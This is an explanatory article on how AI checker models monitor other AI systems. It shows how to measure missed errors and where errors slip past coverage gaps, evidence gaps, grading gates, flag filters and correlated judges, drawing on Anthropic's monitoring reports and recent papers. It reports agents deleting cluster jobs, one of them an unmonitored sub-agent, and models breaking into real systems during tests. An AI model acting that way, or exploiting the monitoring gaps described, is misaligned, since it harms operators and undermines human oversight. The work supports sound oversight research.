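# Blind spots when AI checks AI, and how to review the outputs that were never flagged

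## How one AI model checks another, and what the flags leave out

AI developers and companies now use one AI model to check another's work, and send people only the cases that look wrong. The model whose work is checked is the *producer*. The model that checks it and flags possible problems is the *checker*, which researchers also call a judge, monitor or overseer, depending on the setting.

Developers use AI checkers to review the actions of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. During training, checkers grade a model's attempts at a task or look for signs of cheating. Companies with AI products use checkers to score answers for quality. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already rely on AI monitors during training, evaluation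 and deployment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in April 2026 that it monitors both its staff's use of agents and the training episodes its models learn from.

*Chain of thought* monitoring, in which a checker reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, misses some misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, acknowledges this and says the same of all other known methods of AI oversight. Since people read only what the checker flags, they normally don't see the errors it misses, and the pipeline's records contain no trace of those errors.

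### From the output to the human reader

The producer answers a customer, proposes a code change or works through a long task, and the system logs the result. The checker then reads all or part of the log, together with instructions that describe what counts as an error. It returns a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the output is to be wrong. A threshold determines which outputs are flagged. If the threshold is 80, an output that scores 85 gets a flag and one that scores 75 does not. A lower threshold would flag more of the real errors, but also more correct outputs.

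A filter often processes the checker's flags before staff see them. It discards familiar kinds of false alarm and may summarise the rest, which keeps the workload manageable. Staff then read what remains, decide whether each case is a real error and choose a response.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes this sequence at frontier AI companies in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. The monitoring is "offline", meaning that the checker reads transcripts after the agent has acted, so a flag allows people to investigate or undo an action but not to stop it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct much the same pipeline for a generic developer. Their pipeline ends with a human audit that examines a minority of cases in depth.

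The steps differ in other settings. In training, a checker's grade can feed into the producer's reward without a person reviewing it first. Training material can also be checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of the environments in which the company trains its models, with people ruling on whatever the review flags. Product teams often average a judge's verdicts over many tasks to compare two versions of a system. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses this use for both fixed test sets and live traffic.

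The checks are designed this way because there is too much output for people to read. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for incidents in which a model had broken into real computer systems during a test. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, which was still too many for staff to read.

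The same arithmetic applies to a smaller company whose producer generates 1,000,000 outputs a month. If a person needs two minutes to read each output, reading them all takes about 33,000 hours, the full working time of some 200 people. If the checker flags 10,000 outputs, reading those takes about 330 hours, which two people can just about manage.

### One month in numbers

The 10,000 outputs the checker marks are the month's *flagged cases*. Suppose the reviewers read all of them and find real errors in 2,000. The other 8,000 turn out to be fine, so they are *false alarms*, or false positives. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that contain real errors, here 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%.

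The company scores its checker against the reviewers' verdicts. Verdicts used this way are called *reference labels*, and they usually come from humans. The example assumes these labels are correct. It also has no filter, so every flag reaches a reader. In a pipeline with a filter, the checker can flag a real error and the filter can remove that flag before anyone reads it. The checker's score will not reflect the loss.

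The *unflagged stream* is every output without a flag, 990,000 in this case. It includes outputs that the checker read and passed, and any that it never read. *Coverage* is the share of the producer's outputs that the checker reads. If the company saved money by running its checker on only 600,000 of the million outputs, coverage would be 60%, and 400,000 outputs would enter the unflagged stream unchecked.

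A *miss*, or false negative, is an error that the checker does not flag. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of all errors that the checker flags. The *unflagged error rate* is the share of unflagged outputs that contain an error. Statisticians call this the false omission rate, and lawyers who use software to sort documents for a case call it elusion.

With *M* for the unknown number of misses, the month looks like this:

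| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Unflagged | *M* | 990,000 − *M* | 990,000 |
| All outputs | 2,000 + *M* | 998,000 − *M* | 1,000,000 |

Reading the flags fills in the whole of the flagged row. For the unflagged row it supplies only the total. Recall and the unflagged error rate both need the missing number:

recall = 2,000 / (2,000 + *M*)

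unflagged error rate = *M* / 990,000

As far as the flags can show, *M* might be anything from 0 to 990,000, which puts recall anywhere between 100% and 0.2%. Nobody would take the extremes seriously, but even moderate guesses lead to very different verdicts on the checker:

| Misses (*M*) | All real errors | Recall | Unflagged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,500 | 80% | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
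| 18,000 | 20,000 | 10% | 1.8% |

The company would see the same 10,000 flags, 2,000 confirmed errors and 20% precision in all of these cases. The error rate among the 990,000 unflagged outputs also stays below 2% throughout, even where the checker misses nine errors in ten. Unflagged outputs can therefore have a low error rate and still contain most of the month's errors.

Whoever runs or judges such a pipeline therefore needs to know whether each flag was right and what the pipeline did not flag. A reviewer can settle the first question, which concerns the flagged row, case by case. The second concerns the unflagged row, so answering it takes evidence from outside the flags, such as an estimate of *M* by people who read a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

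Another source of evidence is *planted errors*, which are known errors that someone puts into test material or live traffic to see whether the checker catches them. If the company plants 100 and the checker flags 70, recall on the planted set is 70%. That figure applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. GovAI says the same condition applies to the synthetic attacks, or artificial records of harmful behaviour, that OpenAI and Anthropic use to test their monitors.

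### Random misses and blind spots

Two checkers with the same recall can fail in different ways. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so its verdict on an output can change from one run to the next. A *random miss* is an error that the checker would flag on some runs but passed on this one. A *blind spot* is a kind of input or error that the checker consistently fails on.

Suppose the month held 4,000 real errors and the checker missed 2,000 of them. If every error has an even chance of being flagged on each run, independently of earlier runs, a second pass over the unflagged outputs will flag about 1,000 of the missed errors. A third pass will flag about 500 more, and after five passes in all only about 125 will remain. But the checker may instead recognise half of the errors every time and the other half never, for example because it misreads their file format. In that case,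 all 2,000 missed errors will remain after five passes. The first month's table would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a second pass that flags nothing new is only weak evidence that the checker caught everything, because all its misses may lie in blind spots.

Most real errors probably fall between these extremes, and the benefit of repetition depends on how the company combines the runs. Consider an error that the checker misses on 70% of runs. If a single flag in five runs is enough to send the output to a person, the error escapes about 17% of the time. Under a majority vote it escapes about 84% of the time, which is worse than one run alone, because voting makes the checker more consistent and that helps only on cases it gets right more often than not. The single-flag rule also sends more correct outputs to reviewers. If the checker wrongly flags a correct output on 5% of runs,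 that output will reach a reviewer about 23% of the time.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how far repetition can go. They had two fairly small open models generate 128 solutions to each of a set of problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles, and then score their own solutions. For every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the researchers repeated the scoring procedure 20 times to estimate *p*, the probability that the incorrect solution would score at least as high as the correct one. This probability splits exactly into two parts:

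*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*² is the squared bias, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance, which measures how much the ordering flips between repetitions. At *p* = 0.5 the two are equal. At *p* = 1 the model gets the pair wrong every time, so the variance is zero and the whole error is bias. As the researchers used more computation on repeated scoring, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grew, across both models and all three sets of problems. Ranking one's own solutions differs from flagging another model's errors, so these percentages may not transfer to a working checker. The plateau is more important because it means the models kept misjudging some pairs even when the scoring was repeated many times.

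A similar pattern appears in the answers that models give. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. If all 15 matched the original wrong answer in meaning, they classed the error as "self-consistent". They then tested how well a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers could tell wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is near chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, and that trend may not hold for current ones. The detector would still fail on self-consistent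 errors in newer models, because it relies on answers disagreeing.

A different checker may succeed where more runs of the same one do not. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of an average score when the judges come from a fixed panel. The part due to judge bias is

(σ² / *K*) × (*K*<sub>tot</sub> − *K*) / (*K*<sub>tot</sub> − 1)

where σ² measures how much the judges' biases differ, *K*<sub>tot</sub> is the size of the panel and *K* is the number of judges in use. Repetition does not enter into it. Only a larger *K* shrinks the term, which reaches zero once the whole panel takes part. There is a catch, though. The formula measures each judge's bias against the panel's average, so a mistake that all the judges share drops out of the calculation and stays in the scores.

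Shared mistakes also make it harder to predict how accurate a vote will be. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the actual accuracy of juries of similar AI judges with the accuracy expected if the judges erred independently. The typical gap was about 8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9 on another. A forecast that allowed for correlated errors came within one point of the actual accuracy on both.

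As *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* points out, scoring more tasks reduces the noise in a judge's average verdict but leaves the systematic distortion from its blind spots in place. According to the paper, a team comparing two versions of a product can use human-labelled samples from both to estimate that distortion, or at least put a bound on it.

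## Finding every point where an error can pass unflagged

Blind spots can come from the software around the checker model as well as from the model itself. That software determines which outputs the model reads, what else it sees, how it can record a problem, and what happens to its verdict. An error can be missed or lost at any of these steps, and the fix depends on which one. For example, a better model won't catch an error in an output it never receives.

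### Tracing one error

To find the gaps, a team can take an error that it already knows about, from a customer complaint, an incident or a planted test, and follow it through the logs. Six things have to happen before a person sees it:

1. The checker reads the output.
2. The checker's input contains the evidence that the output is wrong.
3. The checker notices the problem.
4. The checker has a category or score in which to record it.
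5. That record triggers a flag.
6. The flag survives any later filter.

To answer these questions, the team should store passes as well as flags, because otherwise an output that the checker passed looks the same as one it never received. It should also save the exact text sent to the checker, because a copy reconstructed later may include documents that were missing at the time. The checker's written comments help show whether it noticed the problem. For the last steps, the team needs the category and score, the rule that turns them into a flag, and a list of the flags that the filter discarded.

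The team should keep tracing an error past the first gap, because the same error may go unflagged again at a later step, and repairing only the first gap would then bring no improvement. If the checker never read the output, the team can run the checker on it now. If the checker passes the output, the team can add the missing document and run the checker again, continuing this way through the last step.

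With enough errors, the team can put a number on each step. Suppose a month's outputs contain 4,000 real errors, and the steps let them through at these rates:

| Step | Share of arriving errors that get through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pipeline | | 4,000 |
| Checker reads the output | 90% | 3,600 |
| Input contains the evidence | 90% | 3,240 |
| Checker notices the problem | 90% | 2,916 |
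| Checker can record it | 80% | 2,333 |
| Record triggers a flag | 100% | 2,333 |
| Flag survives the filter | 90% | 2,100 |

Overall recall, meaning here the share of errors whose flags reach a person, is the product of the rates:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 ≈ 52%

No step loses more than a fifth of the errors that reach it, but together the steps lose almost half. If the company tested the checker model alone, on complete inputs, it would measure only the third step and get a recall of 90%. Making the model perfect at noticing problems would raise overall recall to 58%, while giving it a way to record everything it notices would raise it to 66% and probably cost less. Overall recall can never exceed the recall of the worst step.

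The rule is exact as long as each rate counts only the errors that survived the earlier steps. Rates taken from elsewhere may not meet this condition. A checker that reads 60% of outputs reads 60% of the errors only if errors are equally common in the outputs it reads and the ones it doesn't. With two checkers, an error escapes only if both routes miss it. Multiplying the two miss rates correctly gives the share of escaped errors only if the routes fail independently, and similar models often miss the same errors.

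### Outputs the checker never reads

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives unusually detailed coverage figures. Two checkers, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, read records of how most of the company's staff use its models. One reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt. How much they read depends on the traffic:

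| Traffic | Output-only checker | Prompt-and-output checker |
|---|---|---|
| From the most common agent software | All outputs with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent takes an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | – | A further 0.02% |

The prompt-and-output checker also reads everything that the output-only checker flags.

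The 25% figure understates what the second checker sees. Anthropic reports that it covers most prompts from the common agent software, because most transcripts contain many actions. An agent's prompt usually repeats the earlier steps of its task, so the checker can come across an early error when it reads a later exchange. If the system samples each action independently and every prompt holds all the earlier steps, the chance that the checker reads an error followed by *k* more actions is

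1 − 0.75<sup>*k* + 1</sup>

If reviewers randomly sample 25% of an agent's actions, there is a 94% chance that they sample an error or at least one of the nine actions after it. The chance is only 25% if the error is in the agent's last step. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 2% even for an error with nine later actions.

Anthropic argues that its coverage gaps probably act much like a fixed reduction in the checker's recall, because it thinks the model is unlikely to exploit them. The product rule treats coverage the same way. But the size of the reduction depends on where the errors occur. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next major risk assessment, reports that the sampling rates had not changed by August. It also reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk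 all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%, so the 25% and 100% rates used elsewhere did not apply to them.

Some outputs never enter the logs that a company uses to calculate its coverage. rud.is recounts a case from the August report in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several sub-agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Dividing the outputs read by the outputs logged would not have exposed the gap, but a count from an independent source, such as billing or computing records, might have.

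A checker can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological material did not run on traffic from contractors providing human feedback on Anthropic's models. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so for eleven months the flag log would have looked the same whether the traffic was harmless or not. Anthropic later ran a different checker over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, that checker flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Either a daily count of all verdicts, including passes, or a planted error sent through each type of traffic would have revealed the fault, because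 the count would have been zero and the error would have gone unflagged.

A search for missed errors can itself leave out outputs that contain them. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier only after this discovery.

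The April monitoring left out training runs, which had their own checks, and most evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged at the end of August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models, so the April table no longer shows everything Anthropic monitors.

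### Evidence missing from the checker's input

A user asked an AI assistant how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed the reply to an AI judge three times without the passages, and each time it found nothing wrong. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and cited the price range. The reply is fluent and suitably cautious, and only the passage shows that it is false.

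The researchers ran this comparison on several public datasets, keeping the judge and its instructions the same and changing only whether it saw the source material. In the clearest test, three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a stronger model did almost nothing to make up for the missing document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document their scores differed by at most 0.022.

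A checker that lacks evidence can flag too many sentences instead of missing errors. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the original article flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, and slightly fewer of the incorrect ones. The checker without the article would look better on recall alone, but staff in a working pipeline could not read that many false alarms. The team would probably raise the flagging threshold, and because the checker can barely tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, many real errors would then go unflagged.

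When a pipeline feeds the checker's reports back to the producer, a checker that lacks evidence can cause new errors. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers that were supposed to meet a list of requirements. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first. After the models revised them using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the models were asked to revise without a report, the answers met 87%.

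As the paper points out, standard judge prompts have no place for the producer's system prompt (the standing instructions from the company that deploys it), the policies it has to follow or the tools it used. These are the first things to look for when comparing the checker's input with the producer's. But adding more text is not always an improvement, as these results show:

| Material in the judge's input | Effect |
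|---|---|
| The true source plus 2 to 10 irrelevant documents | Recall fell by 2 to 5 percentage points |
| Another question's source, compared with no source at all | Recall rose from 61% to 76%, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer (with the true source, recall was 92%, with 7.5 false alarms) |
| A correct sample summary beside the news article | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618 |
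| The correct answer beside the source, for questions with only one | Balanced accuracy rose by about 0.05 |

The sample summary did harm because an article has many acceptable summaries. The researchers think the judge treated true sentences as errors when the sample left them out. This problem does not arise when a task has only one right answer.

When the judge was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source but raised somewhat more false alarms. A company whose source documents are too long for the checker could therefore send selected passages. This adds another point where an error can pass unflagged, because the selection may leave out the sentence that proves the output wrong.

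Giving a checker the full source does not guarantee that the checker can use it. The source sometimes raised balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.639 on one set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. For translations out of English, seeing the original lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

The results on free-text complaints are less certain because a second model had to decide whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. With a generous matching method, access to the source raised the share of errors found in assistants' answers from 65% to 91%. With a stricter method that looked for quoted text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The test on 1,100 claims avoids this problem because the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts directly with human labels. However, half of those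 claims were unsupported, whereas real errors are usually rare, so the size of the gap may differ in a live pipeline.

### Problems noticed but never flagged

A checker can have the evidence and still overlook the problem. Anthropic found that its newer offline monitors would have missed one of its three main break-in incidents, although the transcript contained clear evidence that the systems were real. A checker may also notice something and not flag it.

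*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and is supposed to place the order only after the customer confirms. A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, each with five to nine customer messages. An AI judge gave every conversation three pass-or-fail grades, for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. The researchers compared the pipeline's results with those of people who read the full transcripts, including the agent's use of its tools.

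In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the pipeline had caught two of them (22%). With so few problems, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none, with an interval from 0% to 14%. Judging by the conversation numbers, the smaller batch appears to be part of the larger one, so the two results are not independent. The paper credits the gate with the two catches in the smaller batch, even though the gate failed none of the 100 conversations. Those catches may have come from another part of the pipeline, such as its log of low grades.

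In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, but the gate failed none of them. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge had no category for either, and it marked down 113 of those 114 conversations for "brand voice". Of the 30 recurring problems people had found by then, 15 were in areas without a category: keeping track of the order, following safeguards, recovering from trouble and customer safety.

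Better categories alone would not have helped, because the gate ignored the judge's grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule in the software. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. In another 144, the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality, and the gate passed every one. The 0% therefore does not measure the judge's ability, since a perfect judge whose grades were ignored would also have scored 0%.

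How many real defects the judge's notes identified is less certain, because the researchers sorted the notes by keyword and did not check each one against a human verdict. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. Two people labelled a separate sample of 80 without seeing the notes, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Unless both people missed many defects, many of the notes were probably false alarms. If every note had triggered a flag, the gate would have caught more defects but also sent reviewers many sound conversations.

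The researchers also compared errors visible within one turn of the conversation with errors that only emerge across several. They rated the pipeline's chances of catching an error as medium for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, low for a cart item the customer never ordered, and very low for an order placed without proper confirmation. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. To judge the agent's response, the checker has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart, not just check the tone of the last reply. A wrong total is a borderline case because it appears in a single message, but the checker can recognise it only by comparing it with the cart data from the agent's tools.

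These ratings are broad descriptions without measured rates, and they don't separate what the judge noticed from what the pipeline did about it. The judge's notes mentioned confirmation problems more than any other kind, so at least some of those errors were lost after it had noticed something. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, judging a labelled batch again and measuring how much recall improves. They expect this to correct the labels but to catch few more errors that span turns unless the judge also sees how the cart and the pending order change between messages. They have not yet run this experiment.

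The recall figures may not carry over to other pipelines, because they come from one agent, one judge and small batches of generated conversations. The generator favoured complicated orders, cancellations and dietary requests, which produce the errors this pipeline handles worst. Real customers would probably make simple requests more often, so the pipeline might catch a larger share of the errors. The fault in the gate does not depend on the mix of conversations, and any team can check for it by testing whether the lowest possible grade from its judge changes the final result.

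### Flags that never reach a decision

In Anthropic's pipeline, by contrast, flags are processed further, but a filter discards most of them. In the April figures, Anthropic reports that its prompt-and-output checker flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it monitored. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and a summarising system selected about 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher to read. Across both checkers, staff reviewed around 50 agent transcripts a week.

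Whether a filter can discard 95% of flags without losing real errors depends on the checker's precision. In the month described earlier, 2,000 of the 10,000 flags were correct. A filter that kept only 500 flags could pass on at most 25% of those 2,000 errors, even if it chose perfectly. In general, the largest share of real errors such a filter can keep is 5% divided by the precision, so it can keep them all only if precision is 5% or lower. The limit is looser when several flags concern the same error, because only one of them has to survive. Serious misbehaviour is rare in Anthropic's traffic, so most of its flags may well be false alarms and the filter may lose little, but the 95% figure alone doesn't show whether that is the case.

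Anthropic tested the filter by planting in a day's traffic five transcripts of harmful behaviour that staff had produced for an internal exercise. Four of the five reached the end of the second stage. That is a recall of 80%, but with so few transcripts the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 96%. The company did not run a similar test on the filter for its output-only checker. It also updates the filters regularly without measuring how each change affects recall, so the 80% applies only to the filter as it was that day.

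The filter can lose real incidents. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, and the checker flagged the exchanges, but the pipeline did not bring either incident to staff's attention. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and says it would have wanted to see these cases too. The unmonitored sub-agent also deleted jobs, but that error was missed at the start of the pipeline, because no checker was reading. Recording all three simply as missed job deletions would hide that they need different repairs.

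The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, adjusted a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed, and presents its counts as lower bounds. A company can similarly keep a set of known errors and run it through the whole pipeline after every change to a threshold or filter. The set should include ordinary, moderately harmful errors like the job deletions, because a filter tuned to catastrophes can pass a test made up only of catastrophes and still discard less serious errors.

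The last point where an error can pass is human review, where a reviewer may dismiss a correct flag. When Anthropic reviewed its checks on training environments, it found that people had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A wrongly dismissed flag is recorded as a false alarm, so it lowers the checker's measured precision even though the checker was right.

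## Choosing a checker that does not share the producer's mistakes

A checker can miss an error even when it has every output and all the evidence, and it is more likely to if it tends to make the same mistakes as the producer. Many pipelines may have this problem. Anthropic's offline monitors, for example, are Claude models that read the work of other Claude models.

Language models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train them on overlapping text and use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant. They also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a practice called distillation, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that links these causes to similar behaviour across model families. In that audit, judges whose behaviour was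 more closely tied to the producer's were more likely to wrongly approve its work.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Take two checkers that each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. The general formula is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. In a month with 4,000 errors, 480 would get past both checkers instead of 160. The second checker has a recall of 80% on errors in general, but it would catch only 40% of the ones the first checker missed.

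Correlated mistakes between the producer and the checker do similar damage. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the checker flags any answer that differs from its own. If their mistakes were independent, agreement would lower the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to 1.2%. With a correlation of 0.5, agreement would lower it only to 6%. The checker would also share 55% of the producer's errors, so its recall would be 45% even though it answers 90% of the questions correctly.

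### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of matching CVs to jobs. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
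|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that models pick at random among the wrong options. This sets a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimated for each pair of models from the other models in the study.

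When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same developer, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than weak ones did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Using a checker from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap in mistakes, and sometimes almost none. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

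Simple agreement rates are hard to interpret because two accurate models will agree most of the time anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this:

CAPA = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

The observed agreement, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

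*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options in a question. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. For two models that are 90% accurate on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA is about 0.46.

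Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge will resemble accurate models more. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model, 41% to 51%.

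The researchers also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions accounted for little of the rise. These findings are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity makes a judge more lenient. The similarity scores also all come from multiple-choice questions.

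All of those models are now old, but newer ones still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. Some of the 17 problems may have a faulty answer key, which would make every model appear to fail. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the average error correlation on a mix of benchmarks was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. These results show how much the models' errors overlapped in mid-2026, but they don't test whether the overlap is still growing as models become more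 capable.

The pattern extends beyond exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### Nine judges with about two votes

If one additional checker adds less than expected, a company might try a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

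The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be as noisy as the panel's:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The first five judges already supplied 1.96.

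| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Accuracy expected if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

The panel lost 8 to 22 percentage points of accuracy compared with independent judges, and was never meaningfully better than its best member. On MNLI, the nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and more sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

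Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent shared mistakes. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the counted errors may have been reasonable disagreement with the human majority. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with clear right answers.

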